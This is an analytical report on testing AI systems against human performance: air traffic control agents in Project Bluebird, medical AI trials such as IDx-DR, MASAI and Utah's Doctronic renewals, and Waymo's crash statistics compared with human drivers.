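The college grades human trainees in six areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with other sectors, communication, and human factors, which include a trainee's attitude and recovery from mistakes. Agents receive grades only in the first four. Carvell and colleagues also list 64 behaviours, of which 39 are in scope for agents, 3 are partly in scope and 22 are not. The table shows some of the simplifications.

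| Part of a controller's job | In the agents' exam |
|---|---|
| Speaking to pilots in standard phrases | The agent sends text commands from a fixed set |
| Checking that pilots repeat clearances correctly | Out of scope |
| Deciding which radio call to make first | The agent can send several instructions at once |
| Agreeing handovers with other sectors | The exercise fixes the agreements in advance |
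| Keeping written flight records up to date | The simulator updates them |
| Handling aircraft whose equipment does not report their altitude | Every aircraft reports it |
| Allowing for wind | Testers can switch the wind off |

Some of these omissions concern safety. Warning pilots about nearby aircraft is out of scope, although the controller in the Washington collision gave the airliner no such warning. The simulator also has no shared radio frequency, so an agent cannot lose marks for mishandling a blocked call.

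### How far the instructors agreed

Because the grades depend on judgement, the researchers tested whether instructors agreed on them. They replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each run independently.

Spearman's rho measures how similarly two instructors rank the runs. It is 1 if they put them in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average across instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W compares all the instructors at once, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.64. These are almost the same measurement, because for *m* instructors who rank every run:

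average rho = (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1)

With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 gives an average rho of 0.58.

The researchers also shuffled the grades at random many times, and the shuffled grades never came close to this level of agreement, so the instructors were responding to real differences between the runs. But a rho of 0.59 means, roughly, that two instructors would agree on which of two runs was better about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This disagreement makes the written evidence and the final assessor important.

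Instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees, but they could still share a bias, such as all marking down a safe technique because it was unfamiliar. Comparing the agents' grades with trainees' grades would also help, but the published results include only the agents' grades on the three tests. Carvell and colleagues say that trainees are expected to get mostly full marks, but they do not report how trainees actually scored. Better data may be possible, since NATS (2026) announced that it had used a platform developed from Project Bluebird to assess human candidates in autumn 2025.

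### Results for Hawk and Falcon

The rules-based agent Hawk and the optimising agent Falcon took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August. Hawk's developers drew its rules from expert interviews and training materials, while Falcon repeatedly adjusts a planned series of points and levels for each aircraft. The table shows which areas the assessor graded satisfactory, according to Carvell and colleagues.

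| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit from the sector a condition of every plan. It was weaker at controlling because it searched for efficient paths instead of using the orderly techniques that instructors teach. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit levels, and one missed by so much that two other sectors became involved. Its developers then changed the rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level.

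Hawk may have improved partly because its developers were familiar with the tests. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three tests, and if Hawk took the same set twice, its developers had already received detailed comments on its mistakes in them. New tests would show whether the changes helped more generally.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with the air navigation industry's trade association, CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS suggested another reason for one agent's failure. Developers had reduced how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam, and it then struggled with long-term planning. He blamed a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method. Cannon did not name the agent, and the August results cover only Hawk, which improved after changes to its rules. His explanation may help developers decide what to fix, but an authority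 has to judge what an agent can do in the time available.

### Keeping aircraft apart without ensuring it

The assessor found no losses of separation in Falcon's tests, but still failed it on safety because it had not ensured separation in several situations. The assessor also found that Hawk had kept aircraft apart throughout, but counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. That is about one fault every 13 minutes over three half-hour tests. Tests this short are far too brief for an absence of losses to show a low error rate.

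Ensuring separation means leaving a margin for changes in the wind, pilots who are slow to respond, and radio failure. Suppose two aircraft are flying at 450 knots on paths that cross at right angles, each 30 nautical miles from the crossing point. They will both reach it in four minutes. One is level at 31,000 feet. The other is at 28,000 feet, and its pilot wants to climb to 34,000 feet, which would take it through the first aircraft's level.

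The two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles of each other about half a minute before the crossing point. The climbing aircraft therefore has to reach 32,000 feet, 1,000 feet above the other, within three and a half minutes. An agent predicts a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute and immediately clears the pilot to climb to 34,000 feet. If the prediction is right, the aircraft reaches 32,000 feet after 2 minutes 40 seconds, with 50 seconds to spare.

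But the pilot might take 30 seconds to start climbing, and a heavily loaded aircraft might climb at only 1,000 feet per minute. It would then pass 500 feet directly above the other aircraft. The agent could detect the slow climb and order a turn, but safety would then depend on one more instruction arriving in time.

A well-trained controller could first turn the level aircraft by 20 degrees so that it passes behind the other one. Once she sees on radar that it has turned, she can clear the lower aircraft to climb, because the two will stay more than 6 nautical miles apart however fast it climbs. If the radio fails after the first instruction, the lower aircraft stays at 28,000 feet. Hawk's unsafe clearance may have come from giving the instructions in the wrong order, since the assessor noted that it had applied headings "retrospective[ly]".

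Aircraft in the exam climb as the college's model predicts, so neither the agent's plan nor the controller's would lead to a loss of separation, and only the instructor's judgement distinguishes the two.

An agent's clearances need a margin for slow pilot responses and blocked frequencies, even if the agent can check every aircraft at each radar update and might notice a slow climb sooner than a busy person would. Criticism of Falcon's unfamiliar paths is less clearly about safety. An unusual path can keep aircraft just as far apart, though recognisable techniques matter if a human has to supervise the agent or take over from it.

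Testers could calculate part of what the instructors judge. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, another rules-based agent, which simulates its plans under different winds, with slow pilots and with 15 minutes without communication before it gives a clearance. Mallard has not yet completed the exam, but testers could apply the same method to any agent from outside. After each clearance, they would copy the traffic, stop all further instructions, and let the aircraft fly on with many different climb rates and delays. The share of these simulations in which aircraft came too close to each other would measure how well the agent ensured separation, even if nobody could explain its decisions. The accuracy of this measure would depend on how realistic the chosen climb rates and delays were.

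### Agents that learn by trial and reward

Neither Hawk nor Falcon is opaque in the way a large neural network is. Their results show that instructors can grade a machine's technique, but give little evidence of how an opaque learned agent would perform.

Pepper and colleagues report that the project has developed five mature agents, using methods that include reinforcement learning. Only the rules-based and optimisation-based agents took the exam in the two 2025 rounds. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a learned agent that has passed the exam, but presents this as a plausible near-future scenario, not a test result.

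The published experiments with learned agents involve much easier problems. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to steer two aircraft through an artificial sector. Both aircraft stayed at 30,000 feet, and the network could only turn them left or right by 10 degrees at a time. Separate software combined repeated turns into a single instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees". They trained another network to direct climbs and descents, but with only one aircraft.

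In 100 runs with two aircraft, the first network had one loss of separation, while a version that could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly had nine. The first network still gave an average of 81 instructions per 30-minute run, or one every 22 seconds, although the researchers had rewarded it for using fewer than 30 per aircraft. A real sector contains many more aircraft, and pilots and controllers could not keep up with instructions at that rate.

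The experiment also shows how the choice of reward affects safety. If developers penalise only actual losses of separation, a network receives no penalty when aircraft pass 5.1 nautical miles apart, even if only by luck, so it can learn habits that an instructor would consider dangerous. The researchers instead penalised the network when a forecast showed aircraft getting too close, and increased the penalty as the aircraft approached each other. This encourages the network to act early and leave some extra distance. But each penalty was based on only one forecast, so the network was not penalised for plans that would fail if the wind were stronger or a pilot responded slowly.

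### What a pass would show about a machine

A human trainee who passes the Basic course qualifies only for more advanced training. She must still learn to control real traffic under supervision before she can work alone. Even a full pass would therefore not show that an agent was ready to replace a licensed controller.

The exam also leaves out abilities that every human candidate has. For example, a trainee can understand a pilot who describes smoke in the cabin in his own words. If an aircraft's displayed altitude jumps by 20,000 feet between two radar updates, she will suspect an equipment fault. She can also notice when she has lost track of the traffic and ask for help. The college has little reason to test for these abilities in an early radar exam, but an agent could pass without any of them.

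Trainees and neural networks may also differ in how well their skills transfer to other sectors. A trainee who understands how to separate crossing aircraft in Medway can use the same idea in another sector once she has learned its routes, but a neural network might have learned turns that work only with Medway's layout. Three tests in the same sector could not reveal this difference.

Testers can deal with some of this by giving the agent far more tests than a person could take. BluebirdDT can simulate a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so a 30-minute test takes 36 seconds if the agent can keep up. Testers could run 1,000 variations in 10 hours, changing the layout, the aircraft's speeds and the timing of conflicts. An instructor would need 500 hours to watch them all at normal speed, but software could check whether each clearance ensured separation and select the worst cases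 for her to review. Emergencies would need more preparation because testers currently have to set up events such as radio failures by hand.

### Shadow trials with live traffic

A simulation contains only the surprises its designers thought to include. In a shadow trial, an agent receives live data and makes decisions that nobody carries out, so it can face real surprises without endangering anyone. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta described Project Bluebird's plan for such a trial in 2026. Data would flow one way out of the control centre at Swanwick, and the agent would send its instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

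The project had already run trials with historical traffic. An agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed aircraft in the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results promising, but the article gives no error counts. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that they had recently gained access to live data and still aimed to hold the shadow trial. The project was due to finish that year, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*.

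In a shadow trial, the agent and the human controllers start with the same traffic, so nobody has to adjust for one having quieter shifts. But the two situations soon diverge. Suppose the agent turns an aircraft 20 degrees left while the human controller leaves it on course. At 450 knots, the simulated aircraft will be 13 nautical miles from the real one after five minutes. It may then meet different traffic, and whether it stays separated depends on how accurately the simulator predicts its path.

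Researchers could instead return every simulated aircraft to its real position at each radar update. The traffic would stay realistic, but the agent would never face the results of its own decisions. Either way, controllers in neighbouring sectors would not react to the agent's handovers, because the real aircraft would arrive as the human controller had arranged. A shadow trial is therefore better for testing whether an agent can handle live data and give sensible clearances than for measuring how often it would lose separation.

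Keane and colleagues also want the simulator to warn agents when live traffic falls outside the conditions in which its predictions are reliable. In future operations, an agent could then hand control back to a person. That would be safe only if a human controller was ready to immediately take over traffic she had not been directing.

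## Testing experts with and without the system in medical trials

Researchers can use medical trials to answer questions about opaque systems that simulators and shadow trials leave open. Hospitals make the same kinds of decision thousands of times, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up often shows which decisions were right. Researchers can also choose at random which patients an AI system helps to diagnose, because one patient's mammogram does not affect another's. Aircraft share airspace, so an authority could not assign one aircraft to an AI controller and the aircraft crossing its path to a human. It would have to randomise whole sectors or shifts, which would leave far fewer units to compare.

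London's argument for relying on tested accuracy depends on good trials. Some published trials compare a system with the right answer, some with experts' results, and others only with experts' opinions.

### An eye-screening system that works without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Treatment works best if doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of patients have eye examinations as often as they should. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a program called IDx-DR that looks for this damage in photographs taken at a primary care office. No specialist checks its answer. Partly because of this trial, the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised the program. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

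The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 offices. Staff with four hours' training took four eye photographs of each patient for the program. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and scanned the thickness of the retina. At a specialist centre in Wisconsin, three readers graded the expert photographs by majority vote, without knowing the program's answers. Their grades served as the reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct when counting errors. The table covers the 819 patients with a result from both the program and the readers.

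| | Readers saw more than mild disease | Readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Program reported it | 173 | 65 |
| Program did not | 25 | 556 |

The program detected 173 of the 198 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 90%. It missed 1 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight. It could not grade the photographs of another 33 patients, 10 of whom had more than mild disease. Counting those 10 as misses would lower the sensitivity to 83%, though a clinic could avoid such misses by referring anyone whose photographs the program cannot grade.

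Before the trial, the researchers discussed goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA. The program's results exceeded both, but the formal statistical test was only whether the data could rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial ruled out 75% but did not establish that the true sensitivity was above 85%.

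The trial did not test doctors, so it could not show that the program was better than they were. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Those doctors saw different patients, and the program's advantage would be anywhere from 14 to 54 percentage points depending on the study. The comparison also leaves out the doctors' false alarms, which they could have reduced by accepting more missed cases.

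The score also depends on the reference standard. An almost identical version of the program had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where the readers graded the same photographs that the program used. In the trial, the readers had better photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina, so they could see disease that the program could not. But the thickness scans revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, and the readers had identified only 6 of these cases from their photographs.

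For many patients, the realistic alternative to the program is no examination. Suppose specialists would detect 95% of cases but only half of patients go to see them, while the program detects 87% and reaches 90% of patients. Of every 100 people with the disease, the specialists would find about 48 and the program about 78.

Later use supports this argument about access. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%.

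Accuracy in routine use is harder to establish. Clinics have no reason to refer patients to a specialist once the program has cleared them, so nobody counts the missed cases unless a patient's sight gets worse. Researchers tested a rival program, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screenings in England and found a sensitivity of 95.7%, but that result does not apply to IDx-DR. Newer trials have kept the 2018 approach. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared another program with a reading centre's experts in more than 1,200 patients, but again did not measure how ordinary doctors would have done.

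### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared radiologists' breast cancer screening with and without an AI system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, a commercial AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

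The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, radiologists using the AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives. If the 44% refers to the number of readings, the average fell from 2 readings per mammogram to 1.12, so about one in eight mammograms had a second reader.

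The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years if there is no next screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
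| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the evidence is too weak to support AusDoc's headline, which presents this as a reduction that the AI caused. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The trial was a non-inferiority test with a margin of 20%, which the AI group passed because the interval's upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin. The trial therefore supports using AI to save radiologists' time, with a fairly small risk of more missed cancers.

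Interval cancers show what screening missed without relying on another radiologist's opinion. If researchers had used the radiologists' readings as the correct answer, a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed would have counted as a success, and a cancer that only the AI flagged would have counted as a false alarm. Some interval cancers start growing after screening, so nobody could have seen them, but random assignment should spread these about equally between the groups.

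Interval cancers are also a useful check on the 29% increase in cancers found. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. Interval cancers fell by only about 11, from 93 to 82, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and earlier treatment could help those women. Others might never have caused harm, which would mean the women were treated unnecessarily.

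Sensitivity does not distinguish between these possibilities. The AI group had about 65 more known cancers than the control group (420 against 355). If radiologists in the control group had found another 65 harmless cancers and missed the same number of dangerous ones, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%, more than half of the improvement reported with AI. The number of interval cancers would not have changed. But interval cancers are still only a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to compare.

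The MASAI trial compared two complete screening procedures, one with AI and one without. An aviation authority should make the same kind of comparison before it replaces one member of a control team. A radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups, so the trial does not show how many cancers the AI would have missed on its own.

### What agreement with doctors measures

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, which the state launched in January 2026, relies on weaker evidence. The system, from the health technology company Doctronic, questions patients online and decides whether to renew a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It cannot start new treatments or renew controlled substances.

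Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review decisions afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement measures the quality of decisions mainly by concordance, the share of decisions on which the physician and the AI agree, but it sets no minimum concordance for moving to the next phase.

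In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the referrals appropriate. For every 100 requests, then, physicians disagreed with six or seven renewals and found about nine referrals unnecessary. An unnecessary referral only wastes time, but if the AI sent its renewals straight to pharmacies and performed the same way, the six or seven disputed prescriptions would reach patients.

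Agreement limits how much worse the AI can be than a physician. When there are only two possible answers and the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree in 9% of cases, their overall error rates can differ by at most 9 percentage points, which happens when the same one is wrong every time they disagree. They could also both be wrong in any number of the other 91% of cases, but those errors don't affect the difference. Agreement of 99.9% would be good evidence that the AI was almost as accurate as physicians, but no level of agreement can show that it is more accurate.

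The physician and the AI could realistically make the same mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. Suppose a patient forgets to mention a blood test that showed failing kidneys. If the physician reviews only what the patient told the AI, both may approve a medicine that is no longer safe, and the case will count as agreement.

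Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's application to the state gives a more impressive figure, that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. That figure came from 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and the company's chief executive co-wrote the study. The AI and the clinicians gave the same main diagnosis in only 81% of those cases, so in at least 18% the treatments matched even though the diagnoses did not. This suggests that a matching treatment was a fairly easy test to pass.

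In spring 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, that the disputed cases carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase avoid serious harm, the upper confidence bound on the rate of serious harm will be 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 patients. That result would reflect the combined performance of the AI and the physicians, since physicians could stop a bad renewal.

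By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described pilots with three more companies and the involvement of two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health. With that many patients, the state could randomly assign renewal requests to the AI or to ordinary care and compare how many patients ran out of medicine or needed hospital treatment, which would directly test whether the pilot achieves its purpose.

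### When an expert can overrule the system

The error rate of a system is different from the error rate of the people who use it. Suppose a system is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases. Its user corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but also replaces a share *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. The error rate of the two together is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The next figures are invented.

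| System alone | Mistakes the user corrects | Right answers the user spoils | System and user together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% wrong | 50% | 1% | 3.0% wrong |
| 4% wrong | 50% | 3% | 4.9% wrong |
| 4% wrong | 5% | 0% | 3.8% wrong |
| 1% wrong | 50% | 1% | 1.5% wrong |

The user behaves the same way in the first and last rows, but she improves the weaker system and makes the better one worse. A better system makes fewer mistakes for her to correct and gives more right answers that she could change to wrong ones. The user in the third row accepts nearly all of the system's answers. She does little damage, but an authority that expected her to correct half the mistakes would have predicted an error rate of only 2%.

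Trials of colonoscopy suggest that a doctor using AI can do better than a doctor alone. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides whether they are real. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

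Other experiments show that people can come to rely too much on a system. In one that Budzyń and colleagues describe, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI helped them. In another, doctors reading mammograms detected significantly less cancer when they expected support from AI. The 2005 study that Eadicicco described suggests air traffic controllers may react similarly to imperfect automation.

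These findings affect any plan to keep a human controller in charge of an AI. If the AI handles 999 in 1,000 conflicts correctly, she will see very few mistakes to practise on, and her attention is likely to slip before the next mistake. Testers could measure *c* and *f* in a simulator by inserting bad clearances without warning and counting how many she stops and how many good ones she cancels.

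### Detection without AI after doctors have used it

Budzyń and colleagues also studied how doctors perform when the AI is off. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and switched it on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

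| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who had become used to the system were less motivated and focused when it was off.

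The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists and carry out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, which might partly have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

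Other researchers are more optimistic. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring about doctors who use AI for a long time. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in different periods. Such a trial would need to measure the doctors' skill before they had ever used AI, since any loss of skill could carry over from one period to the next.

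If the decline was real, it affects how to interpret the trials in which AI appeared to help. In the second period, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it. Detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than at the same centres before they introduced AI, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may have come from doctors performing worse than usual in the control groups. Randomly assigning patients does not prevent this if the same doctors treat both groups.

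The same thing could distort the human benchmark for air traffic control. Suppose controllers lose separation in 1.5 of every 1,000 conflicts before an AI is introduced, and in 2.0 of every 1,000 after several years of relying on it. An updated AI with a rate of 1.8 would look better than current controllers, even though it is worse than controllers were before the AI. An authority would avoid this mistake by keeping the earlier rate, adjusted for changes in traffic, as the standard.

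Controllers who lost skill would also be a weaker fallback. An AI controller may stop working because of a network failure like the one in November 2026, or hand back traffic that it cannot predict. The people who take over would have to manage a difficult situation with less recent practice than controllers have today. They would also have more to do if the authority had used the AI to fit more aircraft into each sector or to employ fewer controllers.

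The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction. If using AI caused their decline, frequent practice without it was not enough to prevent that, so regular shifts without AI might not protect controllers' skills either. An authority would have to test controllers without the AI at regular intervals, starting before it introduced the system, to find out whether they could still do the job.

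## Comparing crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars have a record in service, unlike AI air traffic controllers. Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. They had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety page, where Waymo also publishes its crashes and a comparison with human drivers.

Waymo's own employees wrote the papers behind this comparison, and the main ones have passed peer review. The crash data come from reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*, using 50 million Waymo miles driven up to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund and that Waymo lists as a research partner. Their paper is a preprint,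 and they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures.

The table shows Waymo's latest results.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |

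The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they allow only for chance and would be just as narrow if Waymo had compared its cars with the wrong human drivers.

### Matching the human record to Waymo's

Human crash rates come from police reports and traffic counts, which don't cover the same roads, hours and kinds of crash as Waymo's records. The next table shows how much each correction changes the result. The rows use different studies and outcomes, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

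| Correction | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate, without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight San Francisco's injury crashes by where Waymo drives | 11–15% | 10% |
| Leave out contacts too minor for a police report | 183% | 32% |
| Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes | 57% | 32% |
| Add injury crashes that people did not report | 26% | 18% |
| Count only the striking car in two-vehicle rear-end crashes | 35% | 9% |
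| Match injury crashes by place and time of day | 25–31% | 18% |

Location matters because crash rates vary so much. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Rates also vary within a city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated:

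human benchmark = sum of (Waymo's miles in a cell × human crash rate in that cell) / Waymo's total miles

The formula works like the earlier adjustment for busy and quiet air traffic, but uses places instead of periods. In San Francisco, this correction raised the human crash rate by between 10% and 47%, depending on the severity of the crash. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase.

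Waymo's comparison and that of Teoh and colleagues both exclude freeways. Waymo's researchers have published human crash rates for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), but Waymo's safety page does not yet use them. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, a problem the results above do not cover.

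The definition of a crash affects the comparison most. Until June 2025, NHTSA's rules covered any physical contact, whereas drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or about $1,000 of damage. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" for 25 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes and "maybe" for another 39, and counted both groups. Counting only the 25 would have lowered Waymo's rate from 32% to 12% of the human rate. The 32% figure is therefore cautious, but the result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement.

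Researchers also have to count vehicles consistently, because police-reported crashes in the United States involve an average of 1.8 vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A driverless car that hits somebody after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it looks twice as dangerous if it is compared with their combined rate.

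People also fail to report many crashes. A study for NHTSA estimated that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to compensate. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may be wrong for the cities where it operates. It does not adjust the human rate for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its cars' rate of those crashes is also 82% lower. Unreported injuries therefore cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage.

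Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, as long as its car was in traffic and made contact with something. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes they counted, and possibly in 5 more. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle twice, while other vehicles hit them 13 times. Counting only crashes in which Waymo's car was at fault would make Waymo look much better, but it could leave out crashes that its car caused by braking unexpectedly in front of another driver. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more. In Waymo's longer record, injuries in rear-end crashes are 48% below the human rate, the smallest reduction for any type of crash.

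Time of day was the hardest factor to match because traffic counts are often annual averages. Chen and colleagues could correct for it only in San Francisco, where the correction changed the human crash rate by between −2% and +16%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later used more detailed traffic data in *Do time of day and day of week matter* to match 127 million Waymo miles by both place and time. People who drove where and when Waymo did would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human crash rate. Compared with these higher rates, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer crashes in which airbags deployed (80% to 93%), and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

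That comparison is right for estimating the effect on a city's crashes, but it also lowers the standard the cars have to meet. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., when more drivers are drunk or tired. A sober, rested person driving at 2 a.m. faces danger from those drivers but drives better than they do.

### Empty cars and different human rates

About half of Waymo's cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Of these 31 empty cars, 6 were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied cars. If empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. This 39% increase would reduce an 81% advantage in injury crashes to about 74%. Empty cars do spare people from injury, but the results for occupied cars are more relevant to a passenger deciding whether to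 ride in a Waymo. Airbag results avoid most of this problem because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Empty trips also add traffic. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service increased the number of crashes, but that figure is too low. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, its cars could drive five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced and still have fewer injury crashes.

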